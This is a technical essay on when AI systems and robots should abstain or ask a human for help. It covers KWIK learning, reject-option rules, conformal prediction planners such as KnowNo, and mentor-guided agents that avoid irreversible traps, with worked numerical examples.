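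Suppose there are a million hypotheses and the algorithm may make two mistakes. It starts by abstaining only if the minority exceeds 10,000. Each abstention then removes more than 10,000 hypotheses, so there can be at most 100 before the first mistake. That mistake leaves at most 10,000 hypotheses, and the threshold falls to 100, which allows at most 100 more abstentions. A second mistake leaves at most 100 hypotheses, and from then on the algorithm predicts only when they all agree, abstaining at most 99 times. The total stays below 300. In general, with k mistakes allowed, the number of abstentions is at most

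(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

| Mistakes allowed | Maximum abstentions with a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 126 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

The last row uses the majority rule, and the row for zero mistakes uses enumeration. For one mistake, Sayedi and colleagues lower the limit from 2√|H| to about √(2|H|), or 1,414, by adjusting the threshold after every example. The idea comes from a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, using only two eggs.

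The saving depends on feedback that a KWIK learner doesn't get. In Sayedi and colleagues' model, the learner sees the true label after every case, including those it has answered. To provide this feedback, an operator would have to check the system's answers, or the mistakes would have to be discovered some other way. If nobody notices a mistake, the system can't use it to rule out hypotheses and may repeat it.

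The general algorithm also has to count hypotheses one by one, which soon becomes impractical. Sayedi and colleagues give faster versions for some structured tasks. Suppose an operator wants an agent to hold back any message that mentions a sensitive topic, and there are 20 possible topics. Any subset of the topics could be sensitive, so there are 2²⁰ hypotheses, just over a million.

The agent holds a message that mentions a topic it has found to be sensitive, and sends one whose topics are all known to be harmless. Otherwise, it counts the undecided topics. If there is only one, it asks, and the reply settles that topic. If there are two or more, it holds the message. If holding it turns out to be a mistake, all of those topics are harmless.

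Each question settles one topic and each mistake settles at least two, so the number of questions plus twice the number of mistakes never exceeds 20. The agent's only mistakes are holding back harmless messages, and the senders will probably complain about those. A learner that is not allowed to make mistakes can have to abstain exponentially many times for rules of this form.

### Ordinary cases mixed with an adversary's

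An adversary that picks every case can make even an easy task unlearnable. Suppose a picture counts as "tank" when its brightness is above a single cut-off. If brightness is continuous, the adversary can always show another picture from the gap between the brightest "not a tank" and the dimmest "tank" seen so far, so there is no finite limit on the learner's mistakes or abstentions.

Goel and colleagues introduced a milder model in 2023. Some cases come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary inserts any number of others. The learner can't tell which are which, but every label it sees is correct. The learner is penalized for every mistake and for abstaining on cases from the distribution, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) places this kind of model between KWIK learning, which permits no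 mistakes, and standard online learning, which permits no abstentions.

A learner that knows the distribution of ordinary cases can make few mistakes and also rarely abstain on those cases. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that makes at most d · log(1 + T) / log(4/3) mistakes over T cases and, on average, abstains at most twice on ordinary cases. The *VC dimension*, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. For a brightness cut-off, d is 1, because no cut-off can label a dim picture "tank" and a brighter one "not a tank". With that cut-off, the learner makes at most 48 mistakes over a million cases.

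A builder rarely knows the distribution in advance, and without that knowledge an adversary can force far more mistakes or needless abstentions. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove a lower bound for a set of rules with a VC dimension of 1. For any α between 0 and 1, every learner faces some adversary against which it makes, in expectation, at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions over T cases. With a million cases and α = 1/2, the expected number is at least 31 mistakes or at least 500 needless abstentions. With α = 0, a learner whose expected number of mistakes is always below 1/32 must, against some adversary, abstain needlessly on an expected half a million cases or more.

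Blanchard and colleagues found a learner that achieves the best possible rate, up to constants, if the adversary chooses its insertions in advance. When the learner balances the two kinds of error, both grow as √(dT). Yu and Blanchard's earlier algorithm achieved only T^(3/4), with some further factors. Ignoring constants and those factors, the two rates are about 1,000 and 32,000 for a million cases and d = 1.

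These counts omit much of the operator's work. The learner isn't penalized for declining an inserted case, but if declining means asking, the operator still has to answer, and the adversary can insert any number of cases. The feedback also differs from an operator's. Blanchard and colleagues' learners see the true label either after every case or, in a harder version, only after they make a prediction. An operator who replies only to questions instead provides labels only when the learner declines to predict.

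### When the true interpretation is missing

All the guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the true rule is in H. Suppose the bar has no peacemaker, so there is a fight whenever Bob is present, but the enumeration algorithm still considers only its 12 pairs. Ann comes alone, and there is no fight. Ann and Bob come together and there is a fight, so the remaining hypotheses have Bob as the instigator and either Cy or Dee as the peacemaker. Then Ann, Bob and Cy come, and another fight rules out Cy. The only hypothesis left is that Bob is the instigator and Dee the peacemaker. The algorithm never abstains again, and it wrongly predicts no fight whenever Bob and Dee are both there.

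The algorithm checks for an empty version space, which would reveal that the true rule was missing. With yes-or-no outputs, however, the version space can never become empty, because the algorithm sees a label only after its hypotheses have split between "yes" and "no", so at least one of them fits whatever label arrives. Feedback on its predictions would expose the problem the first time Bob and Dee met, but the KWIK protocol provides none.

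Li and colleagues' definition requires the limit on abstentions to hold even if the true rule is outside the hypothesis class H, although the predictions need not be accurate in that case. A system can therefore stop asking within the limit and still have the wrong interpretation. Its questions may become rarer only because it has eliminated the alternatives in H. A tank classifier whose hypotheses all concern brightness would also stop asking with the wrong interpretation.

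Li and colleagues left open the problem of what to do when the true rule is missing from the learner's set of hypotheses. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing the learner's best hypothesis to be an approximation. An efficient learner of this kind still yields an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but they found that learning could be substantially slower than under the standard rules, even for simple problems. According to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels may grow exponentially with the number of features even when the hypotheses are linear. If it doubled with each feature, 30 features would need about a billion labels, compared with at most 30 for a noise-free linear rule that is in the set.

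Allowing for approximation seems most useful when some hypothesis is nearly right. It helps less when the hypotheses are all brightness rules, because a tank under cloud is far from fitting any of them. Taylor and colleagues want a learner to notice when the world contains patterns that none of its hypotheses can model well, and to flag the affected predictions.

They also suggest doing without a list of separate hypotheses. The system would instead keep one joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible queries. It might achieve useful guarantees if this distribution contained a *grain of truth*, meaning that it was a mixture of a good distribution and some others:

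P = α · Q + (1 − α) · R

Here Q is the good distribution, R is the rest of the mixture, and α is the weight on Q. The system doesn't need to know which part is Q. Whatever answers the operator gives, P assigns them at least α times the probability that Q does. If the surprise of an answer is −log₂ of its probability, the total surprise under P exceeds the total under Q by at most log₂(1/α). When α is one in a million, the excess is at most 20 bits, however many answers the operator gives.

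This relaxes realizability but doesn't remove it, because a mixture that gives no weight to a good distribution has the same problem as the bar without a peacemaker. A limit on total surprise is also weaker than KWIK's ban on errors, because a system could make a confident mistake while staying within the limit. For example, it could give a probability of only one in 10,000 to the correct label for a tank under cloud, act on that prediction without asking, and use just over 13 of its 20 bits. Taylor and colleagues add that reasoning with the full distribution would be intractable, so the system would need good approximations. Even thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers.

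## Setting a threshold when some errors are acceptable

KWIK learning, which answers only when every interpretation agrees, allows no errors, but many tasks can tolerate some. If an agent files a holiday photograph in the wrong folder, the operator can move it, and would probably rather move one occasionally than answer a question about every photograph. For such tasks, the builder has to decide how likely an error must be before the system asks.

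### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs 100 and a query costs 5, in any unit that suits the operator, such as minutes of work. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. Giving that answer has an expected cost of 100(1 − p). Asking costs 5, provided that the operator replies correctly. Asking is therefore cheaper when

100(1 − p) > 5, or 1 − p > 0.05

The system should ask when its chance of error exceeds the loss from a query divided by the loss from an error. If an error is 20 times as bad as a query, for example, the threshold is 5 per cent. This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which describes the best rejection rule for programs that recognise patterns.

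Some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out the general rule that a system should abstain when every possible answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining. Suppose an agent is clearing out old files, and the loss is 1,000 for wrongly deleting a file, 2 for wrongly keeping one and 5 for asking the operator. Keeping a file never has an expected loss above 2, so asking is never worthwhile. The agent should keep every file unless it is more than 99.8 per cent sure that the operator wants it deleted.

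The rule needs *calibrated* probabilities, which means, for example, that 90 per cent of the answers given a probability of 90 per cent are right. If a program reports 97 per cent on cases that it gets right only 80 per cent of the time, it answers them at an expected loss of 20 each, when the loss from a query would have been 5. An underconfident program that reports 90 per cent when it is right 99 per cent of the time makes unnecessary queries, accepting a loss of 5 to avoid an expected loss of 1. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

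Language models' reported uncertainty carries some information. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) studies models that place pieces according to a person's instructions. In one test, all three models asked more questions as their reported beliefs became more spread out. The spread could therefore be used to trigger questions, but developers would still need data to determine how much spread corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of error.

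### Coverage and selective risk

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a system that may abstain by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers itself. *Selective risk* is its average loss on those cases:

coverage = E[g(X)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / E[g(X)]

Here f is the classifier, and g(X) is 1 if the system answers case X and 0 if it abstains. The loss ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.

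In a made-up example, a system faces 1,000 cases. Its chance of error is 1 per cent on 600 of them, 4 per cent on 200, 12 per cent on 100 and 40 per cent on the last 100. Each error carries a penalty of 100 and each query a penalty of 5, as before.

| Cases the system answers | Coverage | Expected errors | Selective risk | Queries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | Undefined | 1,000 | 5,000 |
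| Error chance of 1% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 400 | 2,600 |
| Error chance up to 4% | 80% | 14 | 1.75% | 200 | 2,400 |
| Error chance up to 12% | 90% | 26 | 2.9% | 100 | 3,100 |
| All | 100% | 66 | 6.6% | 0 | 6,600 |

Chow's rule picks the policy with the lowest expected loss. A builder who can't assign a loss to errors may instead cap the selective risk and maximise coverage under that cap, an approach that *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* also analyses. With a cap of 3 per cent, the system would also answer the cases with a 12 per cent chance of error, because the easy cases bring the average error rate down.

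El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage is left when the cap is zero. They assume that the labels contain no noise, that the true rule is among the hypotheses, and that new cases come from the same distribution as the m training examples. Their learner answers only where the whole version space agrees, and they prove that no other strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more cases. With |H| hypotheses, its coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

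1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula guarantees about 93 per cent coverage. With a million hypotheses, it requires about 6.9 million examples to guarantee 90 per cent coverage. A learner that answers every case needs only about 170 examples to get its error rate below 10 per cent, because its bound depends on the logarithm of |H|. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that their formula is close to the best possible for some tasks.

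With infinitely many hypotheses, coverage can fall to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the brackets in ")(", and the true rule is a straight line between them. The learner can be certain that a new point belongs with the right-hand arc only if the point lies inside the polygon formed by the labelled points on that arc. But the arc curves outside this polygon however many labelled points there are, so a new point on the arc always falls outside it, and some line that fits all the examples puts the new point on the wrong side.

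Guaranteed coverage can be much higher on ordinary data. If the cases come from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters, the same learner's guaranteed coverage approaches 100 per cent as examples accumulate. The learner is also fast for linear rules. It adds the new case to the training set with each label in turn, and abstains if a linear rule can fit both versions.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) extended the theory to noisy labels and to sets of hypotheses that don't include a perfect one. If the learner may abstain on some region of inputs, it can match the best hypothesis in its set on the rest. This region shrinks with more examples, at a rate that depends on the disagreement coefficient. Finding the region exactly is computationally hard, so Wiener and El-Yaniv approximate it.

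### When the operator also makes mistakes

Chow's calculation assumed that the operator always replies correctly. *Learning to defer*, which Madras and colleagues studied in 2018, accounts for the operator's errors. If the system's chance of error on a case is s and the operator's is h, the expected loss is 100s from answering and 100h + 5 from asking, so the system should ask when s − h > 0.05.

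A system with a 12 per cent chance of misreading a blurred photograph should ask an operator who misreads 2 per cent of such photographs, but not one who misreads 10 per cent. If the system and the operator would each be wrong 40 per cent of the time, asking takes up the operator's time without making an error less likely, even though the system is very unsure.

To learn which cases to hand over, the system needs a record of the person's past decisions. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier together with a *rejector* that decides which cases go to the person. They treat deferral as an additional output with its own penalty, which is lower on examples that the person got right. A small change to a network usually leaves the number of errors the same, so that number is a poor guide during training. They therefore minimise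 a smooth substitute, and prove that it leads to the best combination of classifier and rejector given enough data and a flexible enough model. Later studies, cited in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), deal with several experts, gaps in the record of their decisions, and how to divide work among them.

Deferral favours asking operators about their intentions, which they usually know better than the system does. But they may be worse than a coding agent at judging whether an edit will break another part of the program.

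### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule and learning to defer both depend on good estimates of the chance of error. *Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee even when the system's probabilities are inaccurate, by checking them against cases with known answers.

The builder collects N such *calibration* cases and gives each a score that is high when the system did badly, such as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer. A new case has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. The method assumes that all N + 1 scores are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from first to last. If there are no ties, as *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains, this gives

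P(new score ≤ k-th smallest calibration score) = k / (N + 1)

For an allowed error rate ε, the builder takes k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 400 calibration cases and an allowed error of 15 per cent, 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so k is 341. The probability that the new score is no higher than the 341st smallest calibration score is 341/401, or just over 85 per cent.

Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.70. Then the system gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.30 in at least 85 per cent of new cases. It forms a *prediction set* of all the answers that reach 0.30, so this set contains the right answer at least 85 per cent of the time. A worse model would need a lower cut-off and produce larger sets, but the guarantee would still hold.

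Exchangeability holds if the calibration cases and the new case are independent draws from the same source. It can fail if the builder calibrates a robot in one kitchen and then moves it to another.

### KnowNo, a robot planner that asks

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask about an instruction. In one of their examples, a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

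1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, and writes four different candidate actions. The program adds a fifth option for any action not listed.
2. The model chooses among the options by letter, and the probabilities it gives the five letters become their scores. Comparing single letters avoids a bias against actions that take more words to describe.
3. The researchers have already run these steps on 400 cases with known right options, and have used the results to set the cut-off.
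4. The program keeps every option whose probability reaches the cut-off.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot asks the person to choose, and the person stops it if the right option is missing.

With a cut-off of 0.30, the robot would ask which bowl the person meant if the plastic bowl scored 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. It would act without asking if they scored 0.85 and 0.10. If people reply correctly and the robot can carry out its plans, it fails only when the prediction set omits the right option.

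The 341st smallest score gives 85 per cent coverage on average across the calibration sets a builder might collect, but nearly half of those sets would give less. Ren and colleagues wanted 99 per cent confidence that their particular set would reach the target coverage, so they used a stricter threshold. For 400 cases, their formula requires the 357th smallest score.

Plans with several steps need another adjustment, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Three independent steps with 85 per cent coverage each would all succeed only 61 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole plans, so that the guarantee covers the entire plan. They score each plan as one minus the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

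In simulation, the KnowNo researchers ran 200 trials of each of three kinds of ambiguous instruction: those with unusual object names, vague quantities or unclear positions. KnowNo stayed closest overall to its 85 per cent target. On real robots, they compared it with *Simple Set*, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a chosen level. They tuned that level so that both methods should produce equally good plans. The targets were 75 per cent for sorting food over several steps and 85 per cent for single tasks in an office kitchen.

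| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

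KnowNo met its planning targets with fewer queries. It still asked at least once in 92 per cent of the food-sorting trials, though Ren and colleagues had deliberately hidden some of the person's preferences. The guarantee doesn't cover failures to carry out a correct plan, and in the kitchen the robot completed only 76 per cent of tasks.

KnowNo asked for help more often when it used a weaker language model. With GPT-3.5, which tended to choose the options lettered D and E, it still produced correct plans for 87 per cent of the kitchen tasks, but it needed help in 86 per cent of the tasks.

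### Planners after KnowNo

Stricter targets produce larger prediction sets and more queries. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce both by training the language model to produce smaller sets. They add a penalty when the set contains both the right action and a rival. If the cut-off is 0.30 and the strongest rival scores 0.40, the penalty is 0.10 before weighting. If the right action falls below the cut-off, there is almost no penalty, so training first makes the model correct and then shrinks its sets. Wang and colleagues report lower query rates than with other training methods on planning tasks in a simulated grid world. For truly ambiguous instructions, such training can teach the model what people usually mean, but this helps only with operators who resemble those in the data.

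KnowNo also assumes that the robot can do whatever it plans. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. Its robot samples ten possible movements and predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, describes the outcomes in words. A second such model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and can also choose "none of the above". If the prediction set holds one movement, the robot carries it out. If it holds several options, the robot asks what the person meant. If it holds only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to guide its arm, and learns from the correction.

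A model that compares the descriptions directly tends to be overconfident. If someone asks for a block to go in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole, the model may pick one of them and overlook that the person could be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list what the person might mean, with probabilities, and then average over the list. Kirchhof and colleagues use the same calculation to define underspecification. Asking the model to reason step by step worked worse, because it overestimated ambiguity and asked for clarification in nearly 100 per cent of cases.

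In tests with ambiguous instructions, calibration and clarification raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, or three more successes in 20 trials. People also had to intervene less. When the robot put a cup in a bin, interventions took up 6 per cent of the steps, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and stepped in at will. Yuan and colleagues counted each clarification as a single step, so these figures depend on questions being quick to answer.

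Neither change deals with wrong replies. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that the user always answers correctly. In the kitchen trials, KnowNo asked 67 per cent of the time. If one reply in ten had been wrong, its share of correct plans could have fallen from 87 per cent to about 80 per cent.

Calibration also can't add information that the model's scores lack. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found that robots that answer questions about their surroundings failed to recognise ambiguous ones. Larger models, different prompts and further training brought only superficial gains, because the models relied on the wording of a question instead of what the camera showed. A conformal planner using such a model can meet its target only by asking about clear cases as well.

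### Disastrous errors and unfamiliar tasks

Like Taylor and colleagues, jessicat considers the usual guarantees too weak when a single error could be catastrophic and new cases may not resemble the training data. These two concerns should be answered separately.

A 95 per cent guarantee allows 50 errors in 1,000 cases, in any of them. If 50 of the cases involve a metal bowl and a microwave, the robot can get all 50 wrong and still meet its target. The builder can respond by raising the penalty for an error. If the penalty is 100,000 for an error and 5 for a query, Chow's threshold falls to 0.005 per cent. A conformal guarantee at that level needs at least 19,999 calibration cases, because with fewer, the rank given by the formula is higher than the number of calibration scores. Ren and colleagues needed about an hour and a half to label 400 single-step cases, so labelling 19,999 would take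 roughly 75 hours.

That is acceptable for a dangerous task, but the cut-off would then depend on the single worst calibration case, and the robot might ask almost every time. It may be better to calibrate separately on hazardous cases and keep a looser target for the rest, if someone can identify the hazards beforehand. The objection is therefore serious for a single average target, but less so for thresholds in general.

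Unfamiliar tasks are harder because the guarantee no longer holds when new cases are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Wang and colleagues report that their planner also worked on a real robot in tasks and surroundings that differed from the calibration data. This experimental result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that the planner will work in another new setting.

Some methods adjust the cut-off as errors come to light. *CoCoNav* (2026) tested three of these on a robot moving through a crowd whose behaviour had changed. With one method, the prediction sets grew until the planner often found no acceptable route, and the robot succeeded in only 20 per cent of runs, compared with every run for the other two. A robot in a crowd can correct its predictions because it soon sees where people walked, but a system that has misread its operator may get no such feedback until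 the operator checks the work. If its prediction sets grew in the same way, it would ask the operator about everything.

Sets that stay small on unfamiliar cases are more dangerous. Suppose the Army had calibrated its tank classifier on 400 more photographs of Soviet tanks in sunshine and American tanks under cloud. A classifier that sorted by brightness could give the right label a probability of at least 0.99 for every photograph, so the cut-off would be at least 0.99. If the classifier were then shown a Soviet tank under cloud, it might give "American" a probability of 0.995, form a set containing only that label, and answer without asking.

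## Asking before actions that cannot be undone

Setting a threshold for acceptable errors makes sense when a system can recover from them. Some actions cannot be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file or driving into a wall.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example of an action that cannot be undone. An agent earns 1 point at every step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a state where it earns nothing, whatever it does afterwards. Kosoy calls such a state a *trap*. In a second environment, a and b swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't safely find out by experiment, because trying the wrong action traps it. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it loses on average half the points it could have earned, however long it runs.

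Most guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps or that someone resets the agent after each attempt. Kosoy points out that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments keep trying actions at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

If an operator knows which action is safe, the agent can ask instead of experimenting. Theorists often call this person a *mentor* or an *advisor*. When the agent asks, the mentor chooses the action and the agent observes the choice. A mentor who only watched and intervened might help less. Cohen and Hutter (2020) note in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that people may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

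### The chance of surviving every step

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how few questions such an agent can ask. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input x and either chooses an action y or queries the mentor, who then chooses. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is therefore the product

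μ₁(x₁, y₁) · μ₂(x₂, y₂) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

An agent with a one in 10,000 risk of an irreversible failure at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 10,000 steps without one. The total risk across all steps therefore has to be small, not just the average risk per step.

*Regret* here means the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want it to approach zero as T grows. If the mentor has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent may have the same chance. They also want the number of queries to be *sublinear* in T, so that the share of steps with a query approaches zero. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps and 10,000 in 100 million fits this pattern, but one that asks at every hundredth step does not, because its share stays at 1 per cent.

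The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life people see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so it needs some way to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here m(x) is the mentor's action for input x, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L is a constant. If the mentor would brake at one junction, braking at a very similar junction is nearly as safe as whatever the mentor would do there.

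Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries, there are tasks on which its regret approaches 1. On these tasks, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid.

The proof constructs such a task. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, a range split into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action carries a risk of one in 20,000 in the middle of the section, falling to zero at the edges, so that local generalization holds with L = 1. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps can learn the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It must guess in the other 9,000, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000. Its chance of surviving is about e^(−11.25),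 or one in 77,000.

The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of steps. With a million sections, each wrong action would add so little risk that an agent that always chose wrongly would still survive at least 61 per cent of the time.

This is a worst case, and an extreme one, because knowing what the mentor does in one section reveals nothing about the next. Plaut and colleagues' second result covers mentors with a more regular policy (a rule that gives an action for each input). The agent must know a set of policies that contains the mentor's, and one of two further conditions must hold:

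- The set has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when mistakes are harmless.
- The set has a finite VC dimension, and the inputs are *σ-smooth*. This means that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if the inputs were spread evenly.

A smooth source cannot act as the adversary that makes a brightness cut-off unlearnable, because it shows pictures from the gap less often as the gap shrinks.

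Under either condition, the total regret and the query rate both approach zero. The algorithm combines a standard learning method called Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. The agent gives a weight to each policy in a finite list that approximates the full set. At each step, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights.
2. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor whatever the input, and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
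3. Otherwise, it looks for earlier unfamiliar inputs on which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now recommends. If the nearest of these is too far from the current input, it queries the mentor. If not, it takes the action.

Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how much each one adds to the risk. Suppose the inputs have one dimension and T is a million. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes. Each is within 0.0001 of an input where the mentor took the same action, so when L = 1 each adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of about 0.01. KWIK learning, which answers only when every interpretation gives the same answer, would allow none of these mistakes.

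The agent makes about 100,000 random queries, plus around 10,000 for unfamiliar inputs. It needs the random ones because it can be wrong about an input that looks familiar, and without feedback it would never discover the mistake.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

A system that is allowed to do nothing can easily avoid catastrophe, but a useful agent must also achieve something. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that earn rewards in a *Markov decision process*, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. The process can have infinitely many states, including some that the agent can never leave, and nobody resets the agent.

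They define regret as the total reward the mentor would earn over T steps minus the total the agent earns, when both start from the same point and each follows its own path. Some earlier definitions instead compare the agent with the best behaviour available from its current state. Under those definitions, an agent in Kosoy's trap would score perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

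The asking rule is almost the same as before. A default learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent takes it if the mentor chose the same action in some earlier unfamiliar state within a distance ε, and otherwise asks. It also makes about k queries at random over the run, to keep the default algorithm learning. For states described by n numbers, the settings are

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

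If the mentor's policy belongs to a known set with VC dimension d, the agent has two actions and the states are σ-smooth, then up to constant factors

regret ≤ L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ)

queries ≤ T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

where D is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits. The bounds also hold for a finite Littlestone dimension d without smoothness, and the 1/σ terms then disappear. Local generalization now has to hold for the probabilities of reaching each next state.

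The proof builds on the catastrophe result. Because the agent never observes payoffs, that result's guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that measure how much the probabilities of the next state differ between the agent's action and the mentor's. If these differences add up to a 3 per cent chance that the agent ever leaves the mentor's course in a million steps, it can lose at most about 3 per cent of the total reward to traps.

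Both bounds are sublinear, but only barely when n is large. Random queries alone make up a fraction T^(−1/(2n+2)) of all steps, so the query rate can't be lower than that.

| Numbers describing a state (n) | Minimum query rate over a million steps | Steps needed before this minimum falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so an agent that used them directly would in practice ask all the time. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent past examples at the start could greatly improve the bounds, because it would no longer have to explore the whole space by asking. Keeping query rates manageable as systems become more capable depends partly on finding such ways to reduce the number of questions.

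The guarantee also depends on a measure of distance between cases that reflects what matters for the task. Plaut and colleagues discuss X-rays showing spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a distance based on size alone would treat two very different cases as similar. The agent needs accurate distances to its earlier queries, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't need a full description of what makes cases similar.

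For example, if the distance depended mostly on brightness, an agent that had already asked about an American tank under cloud would treat a Soviet tank under cloud as familiar, and the distance test would not stop it from answering "American".

### Agents that reason about a list of possible worlds

Two earlier approaches do not use distances. In both, the agent keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule.

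In delegative reinforcement learning, Kosoy's approach, the agent can act itself or delegate the step to an advisor. There are finitely many states and actions, and N hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes the environment and how the advisor behaves in it, and one of them must be true. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least some small probability of taking the best action.

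From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor. In the example with actions a and b, an agent that considers both environments delegates its first step, sees the advisor take the safe action, and rules out the other environment.

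When rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. Kosoy proves that regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4 and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4, with a small chance of more delegations. A horizon of a million contributes a factor of about 32 to the number of delegations, but other factors can be large. One is N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, which is about 32 for ten hypotheses and nearly 32,000 for a thousand.

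The agent can also do much better than its advisor. If the advisor takes the best action only one time in ten and a merely safe one otherwise, the agent still learns to take the best action every time.

Cohen and Hutter assume much less about the environment. Their agent considers a countable, possibly infinite set of world-models and a countable set of models of the mentor. Each set must contain the true model. The next observation may depend on the whole history, so the agent may never meet the same situation twice.

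This pessimistic agent takes world-models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among those models. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

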